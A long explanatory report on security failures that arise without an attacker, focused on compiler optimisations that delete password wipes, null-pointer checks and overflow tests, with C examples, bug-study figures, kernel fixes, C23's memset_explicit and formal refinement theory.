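# Non-adversarial security failures in compilers, package ecosystems and learned models

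## What counts as a security failure without an attacker

A non-adversarial security failure is the loss of a security property, such as the secrecy of a password, without anyone intending harm. An attacker may or may not exploit the result later. Such failures arise where people depend on a tool or supplier whose product they do not examine. People depend in this way on compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions; package and update systems, which fetch and install code that other people wrote; and machine-learned models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules.

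*When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* (Howard, 2002) describes an early case, a function that Microsoft staff found during a security review of Windows. The function read a password into a 64-byte buffer, used it, and then called memset, a standard routine, to fill the buffer with zeros before returning. Because nothing read the buffer after that, the optimiser (the part of a compiler that makes programs faster or smaller) removed the call as wasted work, and the password stayed in memory. The optimiser was working as intended, and no attacker was involved. Joseph Wagner reported the same behaviour that month to the developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) still warns C programmers about it.

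The program lost confidentiality. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats security as a composite of three attributes. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, integrity is the absence of unauthorised alterations to a system, and availability is the system's readiness to give correct service to those entitled to it. One attribute can fail while the others hold. Howard's function returned the right answer on time, so it would have passed an ordinary test of its results. The attributes can also conflict. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, points out that a system that does nothing preserves confidentiality, since attackers can learn nothing from it.

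Whether a leftover password matters depends on the threat model, the account of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. The leftover bytes are harmless if attackers can only send requests to a program that never reveals its memory, but attackers who can read a crashed program's memory dump can steal the password. Schneider wants designers to define the threat model before they choose any defence. The programmer who wrote the memset call had evidently decided that attackers might read the program's memory, because there is no other reason to wipe a buffer that the program will never use again.

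The compiler was a trusted component of that program, meaning that its failure could break security because nothing else checked it. A component can be trusted in this sense without being trustworthy. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, takes his version of the definition from the US National Security Agency and illustrates the difference with an agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat.

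Finally, a specification is the written or tested description of what a system must do, and it may omit things users rely on. The C language standard defines what a program computes but not how long a dead value stays in memory, so the compiler met its specification even though the password leaked. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the function a system should perform, not against the document that describes that function. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may notice it only after the damage is done.

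### What the tools take in and put out

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write and review, into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) warned in *WYSINWYX* ("what you see is not what you execute") that an analysis of source code, however rigorous, can miss vulnerabilities because the processor runs the machine code instead.

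A package manager takes a short list of the packages a program needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. It works out which other packages those depend on, selects a version of each, and downloads them all from a registry into a directory. A developer who asked for ten packages may receive many more, most of them written by people the developer has never heard of. Avižienis and colleagues note that off-the-shelf components come with known faults, unknown faults, and specifications that may be incomplete or wrong.

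Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps until its measured error on a collection of examples is low. A large model has billions of parameters, and no single one corresponds to a rule that a reviewer could approve or strike out. Developers therefore run the model on test cases and infer how it will behave on other inputs.

Few users inspect any of this output, partly because it is hard to read. These tools also exist to save people work, and a programmer who read all the machine code would save little by using a compiler. And because the output nearly always works, users come to trust it. Xu, Lu and colleagues surveyed C programmers about compiler-introduced security bugs in *Silent Bugs Matter* and found that some simply trusted their compilers on security.

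### Origin, exploitation and harm

How a weakness arose, whether anyone exploits it, and what harm follows are easy to confuse, but the answer to one doesn't settle the others. Howard's buffer had an innocent origin, and he mentions no exploiter or victim in his message. Xu and colleagues mention a compiler that, just as innocently, deleted a check for an invalid pointer. Contestants at the 2020 Tianfu Cup, a hacking competition, used the deletion to escape the Chrome browser's protective sandbox. The outage of July 2024 stranded air passengers and stopped businesses across the world, though nobody had exploited anything. *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024), from the security software company CrowdStrike, attributed it to a defect in a content update for Windows machines.

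*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, a classic 1994 paper by Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, sorts fifty documented flaws by how and when each entered its system and where in the system it was. For how flaws enter, it mainly distinguishes intentional flaws from inadvertent ones. Intentional flaws may be malicious, such as a trapdoor that lets its author past the login screen, or non-malicious, such as a remote debugging feature that a programmer adds in good faith but that also lets outsiders in. Inadvertent flaws include missing input checks, weak separation between users, and gaps between when a program checks a value and when it uses it.

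Landwehr and colleagues considered a flaw's origin important because it affects the remedy. More code review and testing will catch honest mistakes but do much less against a programmer who hides a flaw on purpose, where careful hiring and penetration testing may be a better use of resources. They wrote that an inadvertent flaw can be just as dangerous as a deliberate one if a malicious intruder exploits it. One of their cases shows how easily such a flaw can arise. After Digital Equipment Corporation got an operating system through a formal US government security evaluation, it unintentionally introduced a new flaw during maintenance, in the next release.

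The same taxonomy's treatment of compilers is outdated. Landwehr and colleagues judged that inadvertent flaws arising only in machine code were rare because vendors test compilers thoroughly. Only one of their fifty cases entered at that stage, a malicious compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984, which plants a trapdoor in the programs it builds. They cautioned that the fifty cases were not a representative sample. The larger problem is that testing shows whether a compiler follows the language standard, and a compiler can follow it and still introduce a security flaw, as the optimiser that deleted Howard's memset call did. Xu and colleagues later collected 122 security bugs introduced by compilers that were, formally, behaving correctly.

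"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing", which Landwehr wrote with Avižienis and two others ten years after his earlier taxonomy, distinguishes objective from intent, which the word "intentional" tends to blur. The objective is whether a person meant to cause harm, and the intent is whether they meant to do the thing at all. The paper divides non-malicious faults into mistakes, which are actions that people did not intend or were not aware of, and bad decisions, which they made deliberately but wrongly, often to preserve performance, make a system easier to use or save money. Much of what goes wrong in compilers and package systems belongs with the bad decisions, or at least with the trade-offs, because somebody made a deliberate choice, such as to use an optimisation. Avižienis and colleagues add that people often recognise such a choice as a fault only after the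 system has misbehaved.

They also supply a chain of cause and effect that separates the three questions. A *fault* is the cause, and it can lie dormant for years. When it becomes active it produces an *error*, a part of the system's state that may lead to failure. A *failure* occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. A *vulnerability* is an internal fault that allows an external fault, such as an attack, to do damage. In Howard's case the fault is the missing overwrite in the machine code, and the error is a password still in memory after the function has returned. Disclosure would require a further event, such as an intrusion or a crash report sent to the wrong person. Whether security has failed before then depends on the requirement. A requirement that no outsider learns the password still holds, but every run of the program violates the one the programmer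 wrote, that the password must not outlive the function.

### Whether security needs an adversary

Many specialists would object to the phrase "security failure without an attacker". The opening chapter of Bruce Schneier's *Beyond Fear*, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, defines security as preventing harm from "the intentional and unwarranted actions of others" and treats accidents as a matter of safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make the same distinction for AI systems in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act, adopts their distinction.

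Lin and colleagues' best reason is that an intelligent opponent defeats defences that work well against chance. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If the danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything has changed. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who alters messages, because the eavesdropper can compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

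Schneider makes a similar argument about redundancy. Suppose three copies of a system vote on each answer, and each copy is wrong once in a hundred times. If the copies fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about three times in ten thousand. But an attack that works against one copy will probably work against the others, in which case the extra copies add little protection. They also make secrets harder to keep, since there are more places to steal them from.

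This is a good argument about attackers, but it assumes that accidents happen independently, as disk failures roughly do. Most of the accidents discussed here are not independent. If one compiler builds all three copies, it deletes the same check from all three. CrowdStrike's defective update went to a great many machines at once. Attackers still differ from accidents in that they have an incentive to look for the worst input and the worst moment.

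Others define a security failure by what the system loses. For Anderson, security engineering means keeping systems dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". Xu and colleagues use what they call an impact-driven definition, which counts a bug as a security bug if it can break integrity, availability or confidentiality and does not consider how someone might trigger it. The strongest argument for this approach is that unchanged code does not switch category when an exploit appears, so a weakness can be treated as a security matter when someone has to decide whether to repair it before an attack. Schneider comes close to conceding this. He advises defenders to concentrate on vulnerabilities that their attackers could exploit, but adds that ignoring the rest is risky because what is unexploitable today may be exploitable tomorrow. His list of threats, ordered from least to most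 pernicious, begins with unintentional blunders.

Official definitions differ on whether a security failure requires an attacker. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST gives two definitions under one heading, protection against "intentional subversion or forced failure" and freedom from conditions that can cause an unacceptable loss of assets. Its entry for *adversity* includes hazards and disruptions as well as attacks. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared usage in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found that the meanings of "security" and "safety" overlapped and conflicted across sectors.

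Whether a security failure requires an attacker is partly a verbal question for confidentiality, since a disclosure is unauthorised only if someone without authority could receive it. The question matters more for availability. After the CrowdStrike outage, the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, denied that it was a security or cyber incident. Nick Selby, in *Cyber Security Incidents v. Cyber Security Attacks*, responded with NIST's definition of a computer security incident as an occurrence that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability, which doesn't mention an attacker. Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything* also began from these three properties. By contrast, ITPro's *It's been two weeks since CrowdStrike caused a global IT outage* quoted the Forrester analyst Allie Mellen's remark that information security "doesn't have a monopoly" on availability.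 Mellen has a point, because engineers kept services running long before anyone called that work security, and a term that covered every crash would no longer distinguish security failures from other failures.

Behind this disagreement there is often another, about who is responsible for a weakness. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the deleted wipe as *CWE-14*, but GCC's developers state in their security policy that failing to preserve such a wipe "is not a security issue in GCC". They don't require an attacker, since they treat a crash or an endless loop as a possible security issue if the compiler wrongly introduced it into valid code. They object that C gives programmers no way to express "this secret must be gone", so the compiler has not violated any requirement. They may well be right about responsibility, but the password is still unprotected. Xu and colleagues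 state explicitly that calling a bug "compiler-introduced" assigns no blame.

This report uses the impact-based definition, with a condition on origin. A failure counts if a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability that it was meant to keep, and if nobody in the process that caused the loss intended harm. The phrase "meant to keep" partly addresses Mellen's worry, because a crash counts only if somebody relied on the system staying up, which rules out a toy program that crashes on its author's laptop. The condition on origin excludes Thompson's compiler and any package that its author poisoned on purpose, even when the effect on the user is identical. The definition still includes deliberate trade-offs, incompetent repairs and innocent flaws that a criminal finds years later.

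## Compiler optimisations that remove security checks and erasures

A C compiler may produce any program with the same observable behaviour as the source code, and the C standard limits observable behaviour roughly to input, output and a few specially marked memory accesses. That freedom allowed the compiler to remove the password wipe from Howard's function. Compilers also delete security checks, for a different reason. The standard places no requirements on certain operations, such as reading through a null pointer, and calls them undefined behaviour. Compilers assume that a program never performs these operations, and they remove checks that this assumption makes redundant.

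### A password wipe

This function is adapted from an example that Ojeda (2021), in *memset_explicit*, put before the C standards committee:

```c
void log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password, 64);
    check_password(password, 64);
    memset(password, 0, 64);
}
```

The array `password` exists only while the function runs. Because the standard library defines what memset does, the compiler treats the call as a series of stores, or writes to memory. It then checks whether any later instruction reads those 64 bytes, and none does before the function returns. A store that nothing reads is called a dead store, and the optimisation that removes such stores is called dead store elimination.

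The standard permits this because a correct C program cannot read the array after the function returns, so its behaviour does not depend on whether the wipe took place. The password stays in memory, as Howard's did, although the programmer has broken no rule of the language.

In August 2014 a user called zatimend reported that, in three functions of the Linux kernel's random-number driver, GCC had also deleted the code that clears sensitive data after use. Borkmann wrote the patch (*random*, 2014).

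### A null-pointer check

A pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer is one that by convention points to nothing. To dereference a pointer is to read or write the memory it points to. The next function is a simplified version of code in GCC report 33629, which david_albert (2007), in *bad code with -O2 if pointer dereference followed by null test*, filed:

```c
static int saved;

void save(int *p) {
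    int value = *p;
    if (p)
        saved = value;
}
```

The function dereferences `p` before checking that `p` is not null. Dereferencing a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume that `p` was not null when the function read `*p`. Nothing changes `p` between the read and the check, so the compiler treats the check as always true, deletes it, and keeps the assignment. david_albert found that the machine code for an ARM chip contained two loads, a store and a return, but no comparison.

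According to GNU's *Global Null Pointer Test Elimination*, GCC's optimiser works out which processor registers must hold non-null values at each point in a function and removes any null pointer test whose result is therefore certain.

On a desktop computer, deleting the test usually does little harm, because reading address zero stops the program before it reaches the test. On david_albert's embedded chip, address zero is readable memory that holds the interrupt vectors, the table of addresses the processor jumps to when a device interrupts it. The read therefore succeeds, and only the deleted test would have caught a null pointer.

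Red Hat describes a 2009 vulnerability in the Linux kernel's TUN driver, which provides virtual network devices. Herbert Xu had patched the driver to stop hostile programs from tying up large amounts of kernel memory. The patch added a line that read a field through a pointer just before the existing test for null, and GCC then deleted the test. Normally the kernel would have crashed when it read through a null pointer. But the default module of SELinux, an access-control system, let programs place their own data at address zero, where a null pointer points. A local user could therefore make the read succeed and, with the test gone, have the kernel use that data, which was enough to gain higher privileges. The source code was already wrong because the new line came before the test, but GCC's optimisation turned a bug that would have caused a crash into one that let a user gain higher privileges.

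### An overflow test

The third example comes from Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*:

```c
void process(int offset) {
    if (offset + 10 < offset)
        abort();
    /* code that relies on offset + 10 */
}
```

On most machines an `int` can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If `offset` has that value and the processor adds 10, the result wraps round to −2,147,483,639. The programmer relies on this wrapping to detect overflow, and intends the program to stop if the sum is smaller than `offset`.

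In C, however, overflow of a signed integer is undefined behaviour. The compiler may assume that it never happens, so `offset + 10` is always larger than `offset` and the condition is always false. This makes the call to `abort` unreachable, and the compiler deletes both the call and the test. An attacker who controls `offset` can then pass a wrapped value to the rest of the function, which might use it as a position in memory.

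Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal that the check is missing, because the program behaves identically for every offset except the ten largest. The programmer can avoid the problem by comparing before adding, because `offset > INT_MAX - 10` tests the same condition without overflowing.

### How many such bugs are known

Xu and colleagues found their 122 bugs in the bug trackers of GCC and LLVM (the project behind the Clang compiler) and in the patch history of the Linux kernel. Filtering by keyword and report type left 4,827 candidates, which took about 1,500 person-hours to analyse. They grouped the bugs by cause and impact into 48 types and reproduced 34 of the types.

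They trace the bugs to two root causes. In 95 cases the compiler relied on an assumption that conflicted with what the code was doing, such as the assumption that signed integers never overflow. Xu and colleagues call this an implicit specification. In the other 27 the security property lay outside anything the language describes, such as how long a secret stays in memory, and they call this an orthogonal specification. The null check and the overflow test belong with the 95 and the password wipe with the 27. (The formal account of why a correct translation can lose such a property comes in the next section.)

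The compiler deleted code in 60 of the 122 bugs. In another 35, it reordered operations or chose unsuitable instructions. For example, PostgreSQL, a database system, checked for a zero divisor before dividing and, if it found one, called an error routine that never returns. GCC lacked the information that the routine never returns, so on some processors it moved the division ahead of the check, and the program crashed when the divisor was zero.

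Of these bugs, 49.2% cause crashes, 20.5% cause hangs, 20.5% leak information and 9.8% let execution bypass a security check. Crashes and hangs are losses of availability, so about 70% of the bugs count as security bugs only if an accidental loss of availability can be a security failure.

The split between the two root causes also depends on where the bugs were reported. Only 2 of the 68 bugs from the compilers' trackers involve an orthogonal specification, compared with 25 of the 54 from the kernel. Xu and colleagues suspect that users know about problems like the deleted wipe but don't bother to report them to compiler developers.

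Some of the study's cases are debatable. Its definition requires that the code have no security problem when compiled without optimisation. One example is a test that adds 1 to an 8-bit variable holding 255 and expects the result to wrap to zero. C converts small integers to `int` before adding, so the result is 256 and the test's condition is never true. But C requires that conversion at every optimisation level, so this looks like a mistake in the source code.

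For *CISB-Bench*, a newer dataset, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) retrieved 35,711 reports from the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and kept the 2,036 for which they could assemble a self-contained C program and its compiled forms. They shortlisted candidates separately with a keyword score and a language model, then reviewed the 429 programs that both methods selected. Two undergraduates who had taken compiler courses independently labelled every program and agreed on 369 (86.0%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.662. A doctoral researcher settled the 60 disagreements, and the final count was 280 security bugs and 149 programs that only resembled them.

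The difference between these 280 and the earlier 122 does not show growth, because the two studies use different criteria. Xu and colleagues count a bug only if the compiler was formally correct. Pradhan and colleagues require that the compiler caused or materially enabled the failure, that it changed the program's behaviour or a protection the user had requested, and that security suffered. Compiler defects can meet all of these criteria. In one of their worked examples, Clang left out an array bounds check that the user had asked it to insert. A later section covers such defects along with other miscompilation. The dataset also includes 25 programs whose source already contained undefined behaviour that compilation made worse. Pradhan and colleagues label these so that users who want stricter criteria can exclude them.

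Neither study measures how common such bugs are in software at large. Both start from reported problems, and a silently deleted check may go unnoticed for years. Pradhan and colleagues state that their sample does not measure prevalence, and their 429 programs come from only 283 reports, so many are closely related. Searching existing code gives better evidence that the problem is widespread. A static checker by Wang and colleagues, which examines source code without running it, found 160 such bugs in widely deployed systems, according to Xu and colleagues.

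Oh and Kim searched automatically for new cases. They started from 34 programs with security-sensitive patterns such as overflow tests, and made ten versions of each by altering its intermediate representation, the form LLVM's optimiser works on, instead of its C source. After discarding 110 versions that misbehaved even without optimisation, they compared optimised and unoptimised builds of the remaining 230. They also fuzzed each optimised build for an hour, running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They reported 23 previously unknown bugs in LLVM 18, four of which only fuzzing revealed.

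These findings are weaker than the total suggests. In the main case study, the original program tested whether `a + 10 > a`, and the alteration replaced the first `a` with `undef`, LLVM's marker for a value with no defined content. This made the test meaningless as a check on `a` before the optimiser removed it. Oh and Kim concede that a real compiler front end, the part that reads source code, may never produce such patterns. Their results are good evidence of how freely the optimiser uses undefined values, but they don't show that any program in use has lost a check this way.

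### Who should prevent them

Compiler developers have mostly answered that these deletions are the programmer's responsibility. A GCC developer closed david_albert's report as invalid nineteen minutes after it arrived, commenting that the behaviour was "as documented". LLVM's maintainers closed all 23 of Oh and Kim's reports, saying that removing checks in the presence of undefined behaviour is intended. In *Null pointer check elimination* (Dos Reis and Moran, 2005), an exchange on GCC's mailing list, Michael Moran asked what could justify deleting a null test when another module might call the function with a null pointer. Gabriel Dos Reis replied that such a caller "gets what it deserves" and pointed to the manual.

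There is a reasonable case behind the bluntness. The standard is the only agreement that compiler writers and programmers share, and a compiler can't tell what a programmer intended. The optimiser can predict the outcome of the lost null check, just as it can for the many truly redundant tests that accumulate when it combines small functions into large ones. Switching off the optimisations that exploit undefined behaviour also slows programs down. On a standard set of benchmark programs, Xu and colleagues found that doing so made code from GCC 17.7% slower and code from Clang 7.2% slower. Many C users would reject such a slowdown, though the Clang figure is smaller than the intensity of the argument might suggest.

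Users reply, first, that there are too many rules to follow. The C17 standard lists over 200 kinds of undefined behaviour, about 180 of which could lead to such bugs. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience of C. About 90% knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48.4% knew that compilers assume it never occurs, and 41.9% knew that this assumption could create security bugs. Of the 23 who had met such a bug, over half had spent more than two hours on their hardest case or never solved it. Participants were recruited through advertisements at four universities and four companies and colleagues' recommendations, so they don't represent C programmers in general. They also read definitions and examples before answering, which if anything would have raised the knowledge figures.

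The same people were less hostile to compilers than the word "nightmare" in the study's abstract suggests. They rated responsibility for bugs on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's) to 9 (entirely the compiler's), with 5 as neutral. The average was 5.81 for bugs that come from undefined behaviour and 5.87 for bugs unrelated to it.

Users also complain that the compiler deletes checks without warning. The GCC manual's justification for deleting null checks, which Dos Reis was pointing to, is that dereferencing a null pointer "would have halted the program". Whether it does depends on the hardware, and on david_albert's chip it did not. He asked for GCC's existing flag to prevent the deletion, `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, to be the default on chips without memory protection. The GCC developer suggested that he request a warning instead, and within hours he filed *Request warning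 on null pointer chk optimized after ptr deref* (david_albert, 2007). Nearly thirteen years later, Sebor (2020), in *warn about null check after pointer dereference*, reconfirmed a similar request and listed GCC versions from 7 to 11 as still failing.

The developers' argument is much stronger for some of these bugs than for others. Someone who writes `offset + 10 < offset` has broken a rule of C and could have written a correct test. A programmer who wipes a password from memory has broken no rule, so advice to follow the standard doesn't help. GNU projects disagree about this case. GCC's policy, described in the previous section, is that a lost wipe is not a security issue in GCC. Most Linux programs use the GNU C Library, and *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a section of its manual, calls the optimisation "inappropriate". Erasure is a precaution against bugs, so an argument about what correct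 programs can observe does not address its purpose.

### Protecting a wipe

To fix the Linux driver, Borkmann added a function, memzero_explicit, which calls memset and then applies a macro meant to hide the pointer from the optimiser. It worked at first, partly because the function was in a different file from its callers, so a compiler translating one file at a time could not detect that the call was useless.

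In 2015 a contributor writing as mancha security showed in *lib* that GCC could still delete the wipe if it inlined the function, that is, copied its body into the caller. In a small test program, the zeroing instructions disappeared when GCC inlined the function. The patch replaced the macro with a barrier, an empty piece of assembly language that makes the compiler assume any memory may be read or written.

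This was enough for GCC but not for Clang. If a function never passes on the address of a local array, Clang infers that the assembly code cannot access the array. Stephan Mueller found that Clang could then remove the wipe despite the barrier. LLVM's developers had already classed a similar report as not a bug. In another change to the Linux kernel's *lib* code the same year, Borkmann passed the array's address to the barrier. He described the danger as mostly theoretical in the kernel at the time.

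In 2020, Arvind Sankar noticed that Clang was actually deleting a wipe in the kernel's code for SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function. A reorganisation of the kernel's header files had left the new barrier out of the file for Clang. Desaulniers (2020), in *compiler.h*, reviewed the fix and called the omission his own mistake. Sankar remarked in the same discussion that the SHA-256 code also zeroed some individual variables, which had no effect under any compiler because those lines had no barrier. Sankar, in *crypto*, found that other parts of the code still cleared the hash state with plain memset.

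The kernel's wipe needed three repairs in six years, each after someone worked out what a particular compiler could infer. The C committee tried to replace such workarounds with a guarantee in the language standard. The 2011 standard included memset_s, but only as an optional feature, and Ojeda found that four major compilers, including GCC and Clang, did not provide it. The 2023 standard, C23, added memset_explicit, which takes the same arguments as memset but is supposed to always write to memory.

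The committee had trouble wording the specification of a function to erase sensitive information, because the standard describes an abstract machine in which nobody can look at dead memory. Members voted 14 to 0 in August 2020 that they wanted such a function, then split 10 to 9 the following March over how to specify it. Ojeda's proposed text says the function's purpose is to make sensitive information inaccessible, and a footnote says the intention is that the compiler never omit the store.

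In a discussion titled *Implement `memset_explicit`*, LLVM's developers later disagreed about what the function must do to serve that purpose. One argued that keeping the store is enough, since security-minded projects such as OpenSSL and OpenBSD had never thought it necessary to also flush the processor's caches. Another agreed that this would conform to the standard but wanted LLVM's version to do more.

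Adoption of memset_explicit has been slow. Felker (2025) had not yet begun merging the C23 additions into musl, a smaller C library, when he answered a question about it in *c23 memset_explicit()*. The person asking had started to see portability problems. The GNU C Library added the function in January 2026, according to Huettel (2026) in *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*. It had long offered a similar function, explicit_bzero, which first appeared in OpenBSD.

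Neither function erases every copy of a secret. The compiler may have left others in registers or in scratch space on the stack, where the source code cannot refer to them. The GNU C Library manual describes a case in which wiping adds risk. A small key might be held entirely in registers until the program calls explicit_bzero, which needs an address in memory. The compiler then copies the key into memory, and the function erases that copy but leaves the original in its register. The manual still recommends the functions in most situations, and says the only more thorough method at present is to write the whole sensitive operation in assembly language.

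Programmers often use the `volatile` keyword instead, which requires the compiler to perform every access to a variable as written. This is a poor choice for secrets, because a volatile variable stays in memory for its whole lifetime and the compiler makes more copies of it. Wiping an ordinary variable through a volatile pointer may not work either, because some compilers delete the wipe if the variable itself is not volatile.

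### Flags, warnings and sanitizers

Users can turn off the optimisations that remove checks dependent on undefined behaviour. The Linux kernel now uses the flag that david_albert wanted as a default. Xu and colleagues tested several such defences on the bugs they had reproduced and measured the performance overhead relative to full optimisation (-O3). They counted a defence as effective if it avoided the bug or caught it during compilation or at run time.

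| Defence | Bugs from undefined behaviour stopped, GCC | Slowdown, GCC | Bugs from undefined behaviour stopped, Clang | Slowdown, Clang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation (-O0) | 78.9% | 211.4% | 93.3% | 170.0% |
| Flags aimed at undefined behaviour | 53.3% | 17.7% | 55.0% | 7.2% |
| Smallest set of flags against all preventable bugs | 75.0% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 8.1% |
| Undefined-behaviour sanitizer | 30.0% | 186.8% | 33.3% | 227.7% |
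| Standard warnings (-Wall) | 20.0% | not measured | 26.7% | not measured |

Switching optimisation off in GCC makes the compiled programs take about three times as long to run and still leaves a fifth of these bugs in place. This is odd, because the collection is defined to include only bugs that are absent from the unoptimised program. However, compilers simplify some code even at -O0, and a few of the cases may, like the 8-bit test, be mistakes in the source. Red Hat warns that disabling optimisation also makes some security warnings less effective and stops source fortification, a set of extra checks on risky library calls, from working.

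The targeted flags offer a better trade-off. With GCC, the smallest set prevents three quarters of the bugs from undefined behaviour, with a slowdown of 23.8%. A project that depends on one particular assumption, as the kernel does with null pointers, can disable just that one. But the percentages cover a few dozen reproduced bug types, and a flag protects only against the optimisations its developers anticipated. GCC can also disable dead store elimination with `-fno-dse`, though Red Hat thinks it is better to follow the wipe with code that uses the memory.

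A sanitizer instead has the compiler insert extra instructions that report undefined behaviour when it happens, so a developer who runs `process` with the largest possible `offset` sees an error message at the addition. The developer has to think of that input or have a fuzzer find it. The extra instructions also slow the program to a third of its normal speed, which is rarely acceptable in a release, so sanitizers belong in testing. They don't detect the deleted password wipe, because it involves no undefined behaviour.

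## Why a correct translation can still reveal a secret

Deleting the password wipe is correct by the usual definition of compiler correctness, so even a proof that GCC has no defects would not prevent it. The definition compares a program's behaviour before and after compilation. It can miss a leak that the compiler causes by settling a choice the source program left open, or by changing something the language does not describe, such as how long the program runs or what it leaves in memory.

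### Correctness as refinement

A trace is a record of one run of a program: the inputs, outputs and other events that the outside world can observe, in order. Write T(P) for the set of all traces a source program P can produce, and C(P) for the program the compiler makes from it. The basic definition of a correct compiler is that, for every P,

T(C(P)) ⊆ T(P)

The compiled program does only things that the source program could also have done, a relation called refinement. A compiler may drop behaviours that the source program permits but may not add new ones. It needs the freedom to drop them because C leaves many choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.

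Refinement preserves every requirement that can be checked one trace at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a system must not write to the network after reading from a file. Such a requirement, called a trace property, is a set π of acceptable traces, and a program P meets it if T(P) ⊆ π. If P meets π and the compiler C is correct, then T(C(P)) ⊆ T(P) ⊆ π, so the compiled program meets π too.

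The converse also holds. Suppose a compiler preserves every trace property. T(P) is itself a trace property, and P trivially satisfies it, so C(P) must satisfy it too. This means every trace of C(P) is in T(P), which is the definition of refinement. Compiler correctness is therefore equivalent to preserving all trace properties, as Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) point out in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*.

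Compilers with machine-checked proofs use looser versions of the definition. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, a source run that reaches undefined behaviour ends in a special "went wrong" event. The compiled program has to match the source up to that event and may do anything afterwards. Under a rule like this, a compiler that treats signed overflow as undefined can delete the overflow test from the previous section and still be correct. The theorem for CakeML, another verified compiler, allows the compiled program to stop early when it runs out of memory, so nobody can prove from the source alone that the compiled program will stay available.

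### When fewer behaviours reveal more

Whether a program reveals a secret by printing 0 depends on what it might have printed if the secret had been different, so a single trace is not enough to tell. Noninterference, introduced by Goguen and Meseguer, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what public users observe. To state such requirements, Clarkson and Schneider define a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of traces. A program P satisfies a hyperproperty H if its set of traces, T(P), is a member of H.

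Hyperproperties can express availability requirements as well as secrecy. One example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

Their smallest example of refinement going wrong is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, with nothing to determine which. Write each trace as a pair, with the secret first and the output second. The system has four traces:

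(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)

The option of printing h adds no fifth trace, since h is either 0 or 1. Anyone who sees a 0 learns nothing for certain, because either secret could have produced it. An implementation that always prints h has the traces (0,0) and (1,1). Both are in the list, so it is a valid refinement, but it reveals the whole bit. An implementation that always prints 0 is also a valid refinement and reveals nothing.

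The requirement that fails here is generalised noninterference. For any two traces t₁ and t₂ of a system, it demands a third trace with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. Take t₁ = (0,0) and t₂ = (1,1). The third trace would have to be (0,1), which the original system has and the leaky implementation lacks. Refinement removes traces, so it can break any requirement that certain traces exist. (Generalised noninterference is a fairly weak promise in any case. It concerns only which outputs are possible, so a system that printed h 99 times in 100 could satisfy it.)

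Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every smaller set. One of these is observational determinism, which requires that two runs that look the same to a public user at the start continue to look the same. Only a pair of mismatched traces can violate it, and removing traces never creates such a pair. The four-trace system violates it even before refinement, because with the same secret it can print either 0 or 1. Requiring observational determinism would therefore have ruled out the specification before anyone implemented it.

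Observational determinism is so strict that it also rules out harmless variation, such as a scheduler that runs tasks in an unpredictable order without consulting any secret. Murray and Lowe, in *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, describe a different drawback. When analysts model a critical component surrounded by others that they assume to be as hostile as possible, some refinements of the whole model describe systems that nobody could build. A property that compares several runs can then raise a false alarm by failing on a pair of runs that are inconsistent with each other.

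Another remedy is to refine sets of programs instead of sets of traces. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes this approach, called pop-refinement. A specification is a condition on programs, and each development step narrows the set of programs that meet it. If no program in the original set leaks the secret, none of the remaining programs does either. Pop-refinement therefore preserves all hyperproperties, including generalised noninterference, and the condition can also cover memory use or low-level leaks. But developers have to write the security requirement into the specification at the start, and Kestrel's examples are simple.

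Classic refinement preserves some security properties, so Barthe (2026) makes too strong a general statement in *Formalization of Security*, a survey of machine-checked security proofs, by writing that it does not preserve them. The common form of noninterference requires two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same public outputs. It is subset-closed, and Abate and colleagues note that a correct compiler preserves it as long as source and target traces record the same events. A deterministic program also leaves the compiler no choices to settle, since it has only one trace for each input. Howard's function computed its result deterministically, so the counterexample with the secret bit does not explain his leftover password.

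### What the source semantics leaves out

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives the better explanation for the password. This gap arises when an optimisation that is formally sound and correctly implemented violates a security guarantee in the source code. The paper examines how people prove optimisations correct and finds that the proofs model the state of the program but not the state of the underlying machine. In the model, a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns, but on a real computer their bytes remain until something overwrites them.

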